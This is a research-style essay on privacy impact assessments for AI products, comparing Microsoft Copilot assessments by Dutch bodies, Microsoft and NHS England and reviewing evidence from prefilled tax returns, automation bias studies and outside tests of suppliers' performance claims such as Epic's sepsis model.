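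These filters show how the author's point of view affects what counts as a risk. Microsoft presents its content filters as a protection. Privacy Company worried that they could also leave things out, and wanted customers to be able to adjust them or turn them off. The Workplace Harms filter, for example, is meant to stop Copilot from judging employees on the basis of their messages. According to Kimmijser, Microsoft introduced it in dialogue with works councils, which represent employees in many European companies. But if someone uses Copilot to summarise a bullying complaint, the filter might remove the part that matters, and the summary would not show that anything was missing. A customer therefore needs to know both why the filter exists and what it blocks.

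### A risk that the NHS left undecided

The three groups also treated Copilot's web search setting very differently. To improve an answer, Copilot can turn the user's prompt into a query for Bing, Microsoft's search engine, and that query may contain personal data. Microsoft mentions this and explains that administrators can control it, but does not include it in the risk table. Privacy Company recommended that Dutch institutions block Copilot's access to Bing.

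Davenport was franker about the danger than Microsoft. The NHS had left web search on for every Copilot user, and it could not control where Bing processed the queries. The assessment rates harm as "more likely than not" and the overall risk as medium. The only safeguard it proposes is to evaluate the decision to leave the feature on. The boxes for the safeguard's effect and the residual risk both contain "TBC", and a comment in the margin reads "Pending decision". Yet the manager responsible for the system signed the document in July 2025, under a statement that the information asset owner had approved the residual risks, even though web search had no residual risk rating.

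No supplier wrote this part of the form. The customer found a risk that was missing from Microsoft's table, then approved the assessment before deciding what to do about it. This may just be sloppy paperwork, and the NHS may have settled the matter soon afterwards.

### The assessments side by side

| Assessment | Risks named | Who must act | Evidence used | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLM and SURF, December 2024 (SLM Rijk) | Four high risks, mainly from Microsoft's lack of transparency | Microsoft, and also customers through training and access controls | Their own investigation and repeated contact with Microsoft | Not yet compliant; small pilots may continue |
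| Microsoft, June 2025 | Seven areas, mostly security and access, with no ratings | Mostly the customer, often with Microsoft's tools | Microsoft's contract terms, product documents, certificates and audit reports | Left to the customer |
| Davenport for NHS England, July 2025 | Five: four medium and one low before safeguards | NHS England, local organisations and individual users | Microsoft's documents, feedback from a pilot and knowledge of the shared system | Approved, with one residual risk undecided |
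| Privacy Company for SURF, September 2025 | Two medium and nine low | Microsoft and the institutions | A fresh look at the earlier findings after Microsoft's changes | Limited use is possible, with restraint |

The table compares documents about one product, written at different times for different purposes. Microsoft changed Copilot in early 2025, so the Dutch findings of December 2024 are not a fair standard for a template that came out six months later. The September 2025 update is a better match, though it covers only the paid licences for education. Microsoft wrote its template for customers it did not know. The NHS wanted to help local organisations with their own paperwork, whereas SLM and SURF were also trying to get Microsoft to change the product.

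The assessors also had different skills. SURF worked with outside privacy specialists, so some of the contrast with the NHS may reflect expertise and time more than motive. These causes can't be separated by comparing assessments of a single product. But the comparison casts doubt on simply telling an organisation's own staff to write the DPIA. If they have only the supplier's documents to work from, they may well produce something close to the supplier's version.

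### How a reference assessment works

SLM and SURF each write a reference assessment for many customers to share. The assessors examine what every customer has in common, such as the contract, the data the supplier collects and the available settings. They discuss their findings and possible fixes with the supplier. Then they publish the assessment with advice to their members, check what the supplier has changed, and revise the ratings. Each member uses the result to write a DPIA for its own purposes.

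This saves considerable work. SURF's first assessment of Copilot ran to 213 pages, according to the Dutch trade publication Computable. Some customers have written assessments of similar length themselves. Yacomine's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2024), drafted for the Information Commissioner's Office, has 169 pages on Copilot, and Økonomistyrelsen's *Konsekvensanalyse vedrørende databeskyttelse* (2026), which two Danish state agencies prepared together, has 245. Few schools or small councils could do the same.

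A reference assessment also gives customers bargaining power. SLM Rijk contacted Microsoft repeatedly before publishing and suggested specific remedies, but by December 2024 Microsoft had made no concrete commitments and had agreed only to hold talks from January. According to Computable, SURF then said it would withdraw its negative advice if Microsoft dealt with the four high risks. Microsoft accepted a deadline of 4 April 2025. According to de Ranitz, it finished early, with measures on all four subjects: how long it keeps diagnostic data, what people receive when they ask to see their data, how clearly it explains the data it collects, and the accuracy of Copilot's answers.

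SURF's September update lowered two of the four risks only to medium, after what PPC Land's *SURF downgrades Microsoft Copilot education risks to medium while privacy concerns persist* calls extensive negotiations. Privacy Company explained that some of Microsoft's measures did not go far enough and that others could not yet be verified. SURF planned to look again after about six months and warned that the medium ratings could return to high.

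There is fairly good evidence that the assessment changed the product, which is usually hard to show because the supplier might have made the changes anyway. Microsoft itself presented the measures as a response to SLM and SURF, and it took them within months of the public advice, after private requests had produced no firm promises. De Ranitz added that the changes would benefit all of Microsoft's commercial customers, so even an English council that has never heard of SURF may have a better product because of the assessment.

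Camden could not have done this alone, because a supplier may find it cheaper to lose one council's order than to change the product. When SURF advises against a product, the supplier may lose most of a country's universities as customers, and it has to answer one detailed set of objections instead of many vague ones.

The same method has worked on other suppliers, at least in getting them to promise changes. Dutch IT Channel's *AFAS past HRM-software aan na kritisch privacyonderzoek SURF* reported in July 2026 that SURF had found 14 high risks in personnel and payroll software from AFAS, a Dutch company. AFAS promised to deal with them by the end of the year, and SURF will check in early 2027. Also in July 2026, Techzine's *Google Cloud krijgt DPIA-goedkeuring en mag in publieke sector gebruikt worden* reported that SLM had approved Google Cloud for central government because no high risks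 remained.

But SURF said institutions could keep using AFAS's software, despite 14 high risks, while they improved their own procedures and contracts. A customer's threat to refuse a product is probably strongest before the product is in use, since a university can easily postpone an AI assistant but has to pay its staff every month.

Bargaining also has limits when the supplier thinks it is right. In May 2026, Kimmijser announced that SLM and SURF had reassessed Copilot and left their advice unchanged. Two medium risks remained: the accuracy of the output and the 18-month retention of diagnostic data. Microsoft was still defending the retention period nearly a year and a half after the first assessment. Changing a policy that covers all its office products would presumably be much harder than changing one feature of Copilot.

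Kimmijser works for Microsoft, so this is the supplier's account of its customers' findings. The earlier update gives some reason to read such accounts with care. In September 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that SLM and SURF "advise responsible adoption". Privacy Company, describing the same update with SURF's permission, reported the advice as "Exercise restraint in deployment" and titled its article "amber lights". Neither description is false, but an official who saw only Microsoft's headline would get a more favorable impression of SURF's view.

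### What each customer still has to assess

Microsoft and its customers agree that a central assessment is not enough by itself. De Ranitz describes the Dutch DPIA as support for organisations that must assess their own uses of Copilot, and Microsoft's template takes the same position. Davenport leaves local NHS organisations to decide which other uses are acceptable and to write DPIAs for those uses. In May 2026, NHS England's *Microsoft 365 Copilot template DPIA* gave these organisations a newer form to adapt and advised that they may need separate assessments for different uses.

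An institution's own DPIA matters because the nine risks rated low in SURF's update are low only if the institution takes the recommended measures. These include a clear policy on generative AI, privacy-friendly settings and the block on Bing. If a university copies "low" into its DPIA but leaves web search on, the rating does not apply to it. SURF also asked institutions to send it copies of complaints about inaccurate personal data, so that the next assessment could draw on real use, but that will work only if people find out that a summary about them was wrong.

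When the Dutch government tried a broader assessment of Copilot, it found that the risks depended heavily on how the tool was used. Alongside the DPIA, SLM Rijk began a fundamental rights and algorithms impact assessment, which the law did not require, to gain experience with the method. It stopped before finishing because the method did not suit a general-purpose tool. Someone might use Copilot to reword an invitation or to summarise evidence for a disciplinary hearing, and these uses have very different consequences for people's rights. SLM described the halt as temporary and planned to look for other methods and seek guidance from the European Commission and the national regulator.

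A supplier would have the same problem if it tried to write a rights assessment of such a tool for all its customers. The DPIA was more manageable because much of it covered things that don't depend on who is using the tool, such as how long Microsoft keeps diagnostic data.

Some customers will treat the central assessment mainly as permission. In September, *Eerste UT'ers mogen aan de slag met Copilot365-AI* (Kuipers, 2026) reported that the University of Twente was about to start a Copilot pilot with 250 staff, although SURF still saw some privacy risks. Henk Swaters, the university's head of information security, pointed to the thorough data protection assessment that already existed. He also mentioned strong demand from staff, many of whom were using AI anyway, and thought it better to provide a safe tool than to hold people back. The pilot's size kept the university within SURF's advice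 on limited use. The university hopes to know by the end of the year how its staff use Copilot, which it will need to know to judge whether SURF's ratings hold for its own staff and students.

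## Why would a prefilled form change what the approver decides?

A manager who receives a prefilled risk assessment is free to change any of it. In principle, the same manager should reach the same decision whoever typed the first draft. There are four reasons to doubt this:

- The supplier chooses which risks appear on the form (selection).
- Its wording and suggested ratings affect how serious those risks seem (framing).
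- Correcting an answer takes work, and accepting it takes none (defaults).
- The supplier and the customer may each assume that the other has checked (diffusion of responsibility).

Nobody seems to have tested this directly by giving approvers an AI risk assessment with known mistakes and counting how many they catch. The closest study is probably *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners* (2024), in which eight practitioners and five compliance experts saw a filled-in assessment of an AI meeting assistant and were then interviewed about its content and ease of use. People can like a document and still miss its mistakes, so the evidence for all four mechanisms comes mostly by analogy from tax returns, mammograms and circuit boards.

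### What the draft leaves out

In 1995, Finnish tax offices began sending some people a return with their wages already filled in. Recipients had to respond only if something was wrong or missing. Municipalities used different rules to decide who got one, so *Prefilled income tax returns and tax compliance* (Kotakorpi and Laamanen, 2016) could compare recipients with similar people elsewhere who still had to complete the whole form.

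About 44% of the recipients had claimed deductions such as travel to work the year before. The new form left these deductions blank, and the share of people claiming them fell by 12.6 percentage points. Most of the claims that disappeared were small. When the tax office started prefilling mortgage interest in 1997, claims for it rose by about five points.

Some of the missing claims may have been dishonest, but Kotakorpi and Laamanen doubt that changes in tax evasion explain the whole pattern. Many people seem to have given up their own money because claiming it meant opening a form they could otherwise ignore. An approver has even less reason to add a missing risk to a DPIA, since most of the benefit would go to somebody else.

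Adding even a rough entry for an omitted item may change how people respond to a prefilled form. *The Effects of Prefilled Tax Returns on Taxpayer Compliance* describes two online experiments on an American proposal to prefill tax returns. People were less honest with a prefilled return that left out undocumented income, such as cash tips, than with a return they completed themselves. They were more honest when the prefilled return included an estimate of that income. Microsoft's template has no row for false statements about people. If the same effect holds for risk tables, adding that row would be useful even with a provisional rating.

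A draft can leave out important risks even when its author has nothing to sell. *PIA-Bench* (Zheng, Mai and colleagues, 2026) gave five language models descriptions of 73 US government systems, asked for up to ten privacy risks for each, and compared the answers with the agencies' published privacy assessments. The best model overall, GPT-5.4 mini with instructions to reason step by step, found 42% of the agencies' risks on average. About 44% of the risks it proposed matched one the agencies had identified.

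Across the five models, the miss rate was 31% for risks about security breaches and unauthorised access, but 91% for risks about people's ability to see, correct or challenge the data held on them. A supplier that used such a model to draft a DPIA could produce one with plenty about hackers and almost nothing about a resident trying to get a false statement removed from her file. The models did somewhat better at proposing safeguards, which could make the draft look finished. They may have done better there because measures such as encryption appear in so many assessments.

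All five models were small, and today's strongest models would probably do better. The agencies' lists are also an imperfect standard, because a model may have found a real risk that an agency overlooked. Zheng and colleagues did not test human reviewers, so we don't know whether an official reading one of these drafts would notice what was missing.

### The pull of a suggested rating

Anchoring is the tendency for a number people have just seen to pull their own estimate towards it. Northcraft and Neale (1987), in *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate*, gave estate agents in Arizona different asking prices for a house and had them tour and value it. Agents who saw a higher asking price gave higher valuations, even though they were professionals who had just walked around the house. Few named the asking price as one of their main considerations. A supplier sets the first risk rating much as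 a seller sets the asking price.

Radiologists' work is more like filling in a risk table, because they grade each mammogram on a standard scale of suspicion. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists a suggested grade for each of 50 mammograms and told them it came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience chose the right grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the least experienced chose the right grade 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%. Most managers who approve DPIAs have far less practice at rating AI risks than a junior radiologist has at reading mammograms.

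Written advice can have a similar effect. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, along with advice from ChatGPT. For about half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. These doctors averaged 73% for their reasoning, against 85% for those with error-free advice. All 44 had received training in AI. Their situation is fairly close to that of a manager reading a confident draft, although a doctor presumably has no wish for the advice to be right.

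Help from AI does not always change decisions. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) describes an experiment at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, in which some reviewers worked under a strict policy on language models and others under a looser one. Under the strict policy, 22.5% of reviewers reported using the models, compared with 91.5% under the looser one. Yet the acceptance rates were almost the same, at 27.0% and 26.5% respectively, and the average scores barely differed. But the reviewers mostly used the models to polish their own text or to understand the paper, so the experiment did not test what happens when the party being assessed writes the first draft, as the supplier does with a prefilled risk assessment.

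Readers can also lose trust in a draft. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025) reports that some evaluators of grant applications lost confidence in an AI tool after finding errors, most of them minor or false alarms. A supplier's draft could have the opposite effect. A customer that confirms the draft's stated server location may then trust the risk ratings too, which are much harder to check.

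### Do people correct errors in their own favour?

Researchers have studied defaults most closely in prefilled tax returns, where one person signs for figures someone else entered. A taxpayer saves money if the form understates their income, much as a customer can start using a tool it already wants if the assessment understates the risk.

Fochmann, Müller and Overesch (2018), in *Less cheating?*, ran a laboratory experiment in Cologne with 213 people, who earned money by solving puzzles and then declared it on a tax return. They had a 30% chance of an audit, with a fine of twice the tax they had evaded. Some participants got a blank form and some a correctly prefilled one. For the rest, the researchers made three of the six income figures either too low or too high. The results appear in Müller (2019), *Experimental Studies on Tax Compliance Behavior*:

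| Prefilled figure | Average share of true income declared |
|---|---|
| None (blank form) | 72% |
| Correct | 88% |
| Too low | 71% |
| Too high | 92% |

Participants changed more than 90% of the wrong figures, so they were reading the form before accepting it. They almost always corrected figures that were too high. When figures were too low, they corrected large errors but tended to leave small ones.

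But these people knew the right answer, because they had written their earnings on paper and could press a button to see them again. A social-care manager has no similar way to look up a transcription tool's true error rate.

Fonseca and Grimshaw, in *Do Behavioral Nudges in Prepopulated Tax Forms Affect Compliance?*, found more inertia. In 2015, they asked 554 British taxpayers to complete an online return for an invented person. On a blank form, 75% entered the right self-employment income, and on a correctly prefilled form 99% did. Another version's prefilled figure left out one source of income. Of the 43 people who under-declared on that version, 27 kept the wrong figure, but only 15 of those 27 completed the rest of the form honestly. Fonseca and Grimshaw concluded that most of the under-declaring was deliberate. Yet 28 people who were given a figure that was too high also left it unchanged,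 at a cost to themselves.

Fewer returns were correct when people had to tick a box before changing the low figure, and again to confirm the change. A supplier that sends its draft as a locked PDF may create a similar obstacle.

The experiment also included a warning that most people in similar circumstances declared more and that low figures were more likely to attract an audit. The warning made no clear difference when it was always on the screen. People declared more when it appeared only after they had entered a low figure, although the number of fully honest returns did not clearly rise. By analogy, a standard reminder that the customer remains responsible for its DPIA probably achieves little. Asking for evidence when a manager accepts a rating of "low" might work better.

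Even a signature may help less than hoped. Wilco van Dijk and colleagues asked some participants to confirm that every figure on a tax return was accurate. This improved compliance only when the form overstated what people owed, according to *How choice architecture can promote and undermine tax compliance*, a summary from the Dutch research institute NIAS. Compliance was lowest when the form understated what they owed.

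Prefilled risk assessments may be a bigger problem than the comparison with tax returns suggests. A tax office gains nothing by understating someone's income, so its mistakes should be accidental, but a supplier benefits from understating a risk. Understatements were also the errors the taxpayers were least willing to correct.

### Each side may think the other has checked

A surgery manager who sees that Heidi's own data protection officer approved its DPIA could reasonably assume that an expert had looked at the safeguards. But Heidi could expect each surgery to test them against its own working habits. Neither would be acting in bad faith, but possibly nobody would find out whether doctors have time to correct the summaries.

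Some experimental evidence suggests that people check work less carefully when it has already been checked. In *Lean Back or Lean In?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked 42 people to look for defects in images of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and half saw boards that a robot had apparently inspected first. Towards the end, the robot missed five defects. People working alone found an average of 4.2 of them, and those working after the robot found 3.3. Both groups searched nearly the whole of each board, so the second group seems to have looked without paying full attention. A manager could likewise read every page of a DPIA and still miss a weak answer.

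Software companies have a version of the same problem. In a single interview remark reported in *Privy* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a participant said that when outside privacy teams raise no issue, "then we're not responsible for it". Neither study measured what happens between a supplier and its customer, and this mechanism has the weakest evidence of the four.

### When is an answer worth checking?

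Suppose an approver checks an answer only if the expected loss from an error is greater than the cost of checking. As a formula, they check when

p × s × H > c

where p is the chance, as the approver sees it, that the answer is wrong, H is the total harm if it is wrong, s is the share of that harm that falls on the approver's own organisation, and c is the cost of the check. For simplicity, assume that a check always finds the error. Kotakorpi and Laamanen use similar reasoning for taxpayers, who amend a return only if the gain is worth the trouble.

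Take the answer "risk of inaccurate summaries: low". A council could test it by comparing some summaries with the recordings, which might take £400 of staff time. The smallest harm that would make this worthwhile is c ÷ (p × s). With invented figures for the rest, a confident draft and harm to outsiders have these effects:

| Draft and harm | p | s | Smallest harm worth checking |
|---|---|---|---|
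| Tentative draft, council bears all the harm | 10% | 1 | £4,000 |
| Confident draft, council bears all the harm | 2% | 1 | £20,000 |
| Tentative draft, residents bear most of the harm | 10% | 0.25 | £16,000 |
| Confident draft, residents bear most of the harm | 2% | 0.25 | £80,000 |

If a wrong answer would do £30,000 of harm, the council would check it in every case but the last. In that case, the council expects to lose only £150 itself, so it skips the £400 check. But the total expected harm, counting everyone's losses, is more than the check would cost. It is £600 if the supplier's confidence is justified, and £3,000 if the true chance of an error is still 10%.

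Suppliers can also raise the cost of checking by keeping test results secret or writing badly. Zheng and colleagues found that even the agencies' own privacy assessments fell in the "very difficult" range on a standard readability scale, and that the models' versions were even harder to read. But a supplier could also lower the cost of a check to £50 by attaching sample recordings, transcripts and error counts. In the last row of the table, the smallest harm worth checking would then fall from £80,000 to £10,000, and the council would check.

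The model assumes people are more selfish than they are. In the Cologne experiment, fines averaged 60 cents for every €1 of tax evaded, so a purely selfish person would have declared nothing, yet people with blank forms declared 72% of their income. Many approvers will similarly check an answer because it is their job. The model also makes approval look more thorough than it is, because it covers only the answers on the form, and nobody considers whether to check a risk that nobody has mentioned. An approver who is keen to start may also be less willing to check because finding an error would cause a delay.

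### What a good draft can add

Without a draft, many customers would not know where to begin, and a good one could lead them to questions they would never have asked. The comparison so far has assumed a customer who would otherwise think hard about the risks.

Lee and colleagues tested this with 24 people who worked on AI products but were not privacy experts. Each assessed either an AI meeting assistant (somewhat like Magic Notes) or a social media feature. Half used a written template, and half went through the same steps with suggestions from a language model. Thirteen privacy experts then rated the results without knowing which version each person had used.

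The suggestions helped a good deal. On a six-point scale, the experts rated the relevance of the risks at an average of 5.1 with suggestions and 4.1 without. For how well the safeguards dealt with the risks, the averages were 4.4 and 3.4. One participant said several risks "wouldn't come up" unprompted but were easy to recognise on the screen. This is good evidence against telling every small council to write its assessment without suggestions.

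The experiment is weaker evidence about a supplier's draft. The researchers had no product to sell, and both versions of their tool used the same list of 12 types of privacy risk, which limits how much a draft can leave out. They planted no errors, so the experiment cannot show how many bad suggestions people would have accepted. One participant worried that less experienced colleagues might think "sure, this looks good". Participants considered their safeguards effective for 78% of the risks, while the experts' average score for the safeguards' effectiveness was slightly below "slightly agree".

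Tax returns also offer some support for prefilling. Australia's tax office, the ATO (2026), reported that people who filed before their prefilled data arrived were more than twice as likely to have their returns amended. This may partly be because hasty people make more mistakes. The tax office also checks returns against outside data, much of which presumably goes into the prefilled form, so people who wait for the form have an advantage. A DPIA has no comparable set of correct answers to check against.

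Some participants in the *Privy* study wrote down their own ideas before reading the model's suggestions, to avoid being biased by them. One proposed that the tool withhold its suggestions until the user had written something. Before anyone opens a supplier's draft, a council could likewise spend an hour with a few social workers listing what might go wrong.

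## How good are the assessments that suppliers and customers write?

How much a customer loses by accepting its supplier's draft depends on how good the draft is and what the customer would have written without it. The evidence about suppliers' drafts is much better than the evidence about customers' own assessments. Researchers have scored suppliers' answers to standard questions, and hospitals have checked some suppliers' performance figures against what happened to their own patients. Customers' assessments are harder to study because most organisations never publish them.

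### What suppliers disclose when a customer asks

The GovAI FactSheet, the standard form on which suppliers describe their AI products to American public bodies, has 23 open questions on topics including the product's purpose, training data and test results. Answers can be any length. *Disclosure or Marketing?*, an April 2026 paper by three researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and one from TechBetter, examines 39 completed forms.

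Two of the researchers scored the answers separately and then discussed their disagreements. They used a three-point scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group. An answer got one point if it disclosed little or nothing relevant, two if it was partly informative and three if it gave real detail. The team also interviewed 19 people, nine on the suppliers' side and ten in public bodies.

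Suppliers were best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 got the top score for describing intended use and its limits. Twenty-two got the lowest score for describing training data. One of them wrote only that the customer's staff had trained the model, and another mentioned "tens of thousands of images" without describing them. Ten suppliers got the middle score on training data, often because they named the type of data but not its origin. For example, the maker of a tool that reviews permit applications had used old project files from municipalities but did not name the municipalities.

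The answers about performance were worse. Twenty-one suppliers gave no results, although the form has a question about current performance. Of those, 18 named a measure such as accuracy but gave no number. The rest of the 39 got the middle score, and none got the top one. One supplier reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". A city can do little with that figure unless it knows which questions the supplier asked the system and who decided which answers were right. No supplier reported a test on public data, so a city could not easily compare two products.

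Some suppliers gave marketing figures instead. One reported that its product cut the time spent writing reports by 70 to 90 percent, which doesn't measure mistakes in the reports. Another answered the question about bias by citing a mandatory human review. South Wales Police gave much the same answer about facial recognition, and the Court of Appeal rejected it.

A FactSheet covers many of the facts a customer needs to rate risks, but it is not an impact assessment, because the supplier does not rate any risks on it. The scores may even overstate how well suppliers do in general, because these suppliers had chosen to deal with a coalition that promotes responsible AI. But they were writing for a searchable public register, and a supplier may tell a customer much more in private. We therefore can't infer from the study how thorough a confidential draft DPIA would be.

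### Why suppliers hold back

Suppliers told the interviewers they worried about competitors learning their methods, which one interviewee called "our edge". Anyone can ask an American public body for its records, so a supplier that explains its methods to a city may also be explaining them to its rivals.

Other suppliers did not have the information. Many build their products on another company's language model and don't know what data went into it. Some suggested adding standard answers for the most common models, so that hundreds of small firms would not each have to guess.

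Suppliers also saw the form as advertising. A one-person company wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product, and a city may well first hear of a product through the register. Not every customer wanted technical detail. A finance specialist in a small city cared whether a product solved the problem, not how it worked. The coalition mostly checks that forms are complete and leaves each public body to judge the answers, so a supplier risks little by giving vague answers.

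*Disclosure or Marketing?* concludes that the FactSheet works better as the start of a conversation than as a basis for judging a product. A privacy specialist at one city described a supplier that answered imperfectly but openly, because it knew the city was not trying to catch it out. A city that reads about a "mandatory human review" can ask who does the review and how long they have for each case. The researchers advise the coalition against certifying products on FactSheets alone and suggest adding independent audits, pilots and tests.

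This seems right for a city that has somebody to hold the conversation. However, a supplier's text often ends up in a document that a manager signs. A reader might question "high accuracy" on a FactSheet, but once somebody has pasted it into a DPIA, it looks like the customer's own finding.

### What happened when hospitals checked Epic's figures

A number that a supplier provides may still be wrong. Hospitals are a good place to check, because they record what later happened to each patient. Epic Systems, the American company whose software holds more than 325 million patient records, also offers hospitals tools that predict which patients will get worse. In 2018 it released a tool for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

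Researchers usually grade such tools with a measure called the AUROC, which is the probability that the tool gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. A perfect tool scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

Epic reported between 0.76 and 0.83 for the sepsis tool. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test on more than 38,000 hospital stays and found 0.63. The tool missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital patients, according to Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. Results at other hospitals varied widely, from 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

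Sepsis is the famous case, and a famous case may be unrepresentative. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, looked for every outside test of Epic's prediction tools published between January 2018 and August 2025. They found 22 studies, covering more than 2.3 million patients, and set the results against Epic's own:

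| What the tool predicts | Epic's AUROC | AUROC in outside tests | Outside studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 3 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 2 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 | 3 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 5 |
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 | 7 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1 |

Epic's figure is higher in every row, though only barely in the last two. If the differences were only luck, some of the outside tests should have produced higher figures than Epic's. But this could happen without Epic exaggerating. Epic develops its tools on data from a few hospitals, and a prediction tool often does worse on patients unlike those in its development data. Some of the outside studies also covered unusual groups, such as people with cancer or Covid. Even within one network of nine hospitals, the first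 sepsis tool's scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.72.

The sepsis tool also used antibiotic orders as one of its warning signs, and Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, think this may help to explain the poor results. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a tool that reacts to the order can look good in a test without telling the doctor anything new. The AUROC in a supplier's draft would not reveal this problem.

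### The second sepsis model

Epic released a new version in 2022 that addressed several of these criticisms and let each hospital tune the model to its own past patients. Epic reported 0.83 to 0.86 for it, according to Wong and colleagues, who cite a Microsoft Teams meeting with two people at the company. Wong and colleagues tested the model on 227,091 hospital visits at four large American health systems, all of which had tuned it first, and got between 0.82 and 0.92.

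So Epic's claim about the second version held up. It did better than the first version at all four sites, and the researchers found no sign that it worked disproportionately badly for patients of a particular sex or race. The outside tests of the first version probably contributed to this improvement, though Epic might have improved the tool anyway. An assessment that cites the 2021 failure to describe Epic's current product is out of date. But more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, so each customer needs to know which version it has.

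An accurate figure can also leave out what the customer most needs to know. The AUROC at Michigan was 0.82, very close to Epic's range. Take 1,000 patients there, of whom about 41 will develop sepsis. The researchers set the alert threshold so that the tool would catch 60% of cases, and at that setting:

- it correctly flags about 25 of the 41 patients with sepsis
- it wrongly flags 17% of the other 959, or about 163 patients
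- about 188 patients therefore trigger an alert, and only 13% of them have sepsis

About seven in eight alerts are false because so few patients have sepsis. A risk assessment should cover whether nurses will still respond to the true ones. That depends on the hospital's staffing and habits, so Epic cannot put the answer in a standard document.

The alert threshold needed to catch 60% of cases also varied between hospitals. It was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so Michigan would have caught fewer cases if it had copied Emory's setting. Wong and colleagues advise every hospital to test the model locally before relying on it, and so do Patel and colleagues.

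### Is there independent evidence behind other products?

Epic's tools are unusually well studied. A hospital that buys an AI product to read scans may find no outside test of it. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, searched for peer-reviewed studies of 173 such products from 90 suppliers, approved for sale in the EU. By March 2023, 66% had at least one, compared with 36% of 100 products in a similar review in 2020. EU law requires suppliers to have clinical evidence, but the evidence they submit for approval is not public, so customers often depend on studies published in journals.

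That is an improvement, although much of the new evidence comes from the suppliers. The share of papers with no tie to the supplier was 49% in the 2020 review and 45% among the papers added since, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most papers tested how well the software worked, not the effects of using it. Only 31% of the products had a study of whether they changed doctors' decisions, patients' health or costs.

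Newer specialities have less public evidence. *Public evidence on AI products for digital pathology* found a peer-reviewed outside test for 42% of 26 approved products. In Japan, *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* examined the public information on patients in 20 tests of software working alone. None of the test reports gave the patients' sex, age and ethnicity in full, and 16 gave only the number of cases. A hospital with many elderly patients could not tell from those reports whether the software had been tested on many people that age.

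Of 1,357 AI medical devices that the American regulator had authorised by December 2025, Abulibdeh and colleagues linked 34 to a registered trial. Companies sponsored 32 of those trials, and only three measured something that matters directly to patients, such as survival or serious illness. These counts are probably too low, because the researchers found the trials mostly through links in the regulator's summaries, which would not include trials started after authorisation. But the share of devices with a trial would still be small unless the researchers had missed a great many trials.

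If suppliers' interests were the main reason for optimistic figures, studies that suppliers pay for should look clearly better than the rest. The evidence is mixed. *Artificial intelligence in commercial fracture detection products* compared four industry-funded studies of software that finds broken bones with 11 others. In the funded studies, the software caught 94% of fractures, against 89% in the others, but it correctly cleared 86% of cases without a fracture, against 90%. The margins of error overlap, so funding may have made no difference.

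A change of setting seems to matter more. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* reports that commercial software for detecting bleeding in the brain caught about 8% fewer cases in real use than in controlled tests. For researchers' non-commercial software, the drop was about 7%. *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography* found that commercial products caught 77% of fractures and non-commercial ones 88%. The commercial products were all tested on outside data by people independent of their developers, while some of the others were tested on data from the same source as their training data.

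These comparisons suggest that even an honest supplier's figures will often be too high for a particular customer, though a conflict of interest can still affect which tests a supplier runs and which results it publishes. Asking the supplier to promise that its numbers are true is sensible but won't solve the problem, so someone has to test the product where people will use it.

All this evidence comes from medicine, where regulators demand testing and researchers have the records to repeat it. A council buying transcription software can expect less testing and fewer attempts to repeat it.

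### What reviews of customers' assessments have found

Far fewer studies review DPIAs themselves. Before the GDPR was finalised, *How Good are PIA Reports* noted that almost nobody had studied actual reports of privacy impact assessments, the older and broader name for this kind of exercise. *Privacy impact assessment reports* compared reports from five countries and called for more case studies of how closely assessors followed their own countries' methods.

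About ten years later, the evidence had improved less than one might hope. *Privacy Impact Assessments in the Wild* (2024) reviewed the research on how organisations carry out these assessments and found 28 qualitative studies, many with weak methods, and only four quantitative ones. Any figure for the percentage of DPIAs that are adequate is therefore based on very little evidence.

In February 2020 the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection regulator for the EU's own institutions, surveyed them on how they used data protection impact assessments (DPIAs) (EDPS, 2020). According to Lexgo's *Data protection impact assessments* (2020), a legal news summary, 39 institutions replied and the EDPS reviewed 17 finished assessments. Lexgo thought this was the first comparative study of its kind. The sample is small, and probably favourable because these institutions have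 their own specialist regulator.

The EDPS repeated the survey in 2024, partly because few institutions had consulted it in advance, as García Sánchez (2024) told their data protection officers in *EDPS DPIA Survey 2024*. Institutions must consult the EDPS only when a residual risk is still high. They may have reduced nearly all their risks, or they may have underestimated the risks that remained. A count of consultations cannot distinguish the two.

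National regulators have found problems with both suppliers and customers. Twenty-two European data protection authorities looked in 2022 at how about 100 public bodies used cloud services. In its report on the exercise, the European Data Protection Board told public bodies to carry out a DPIA and described how hard they found it to negotiate with large suppliers. Customers that cannot change a contract may see little point in recording its problems.

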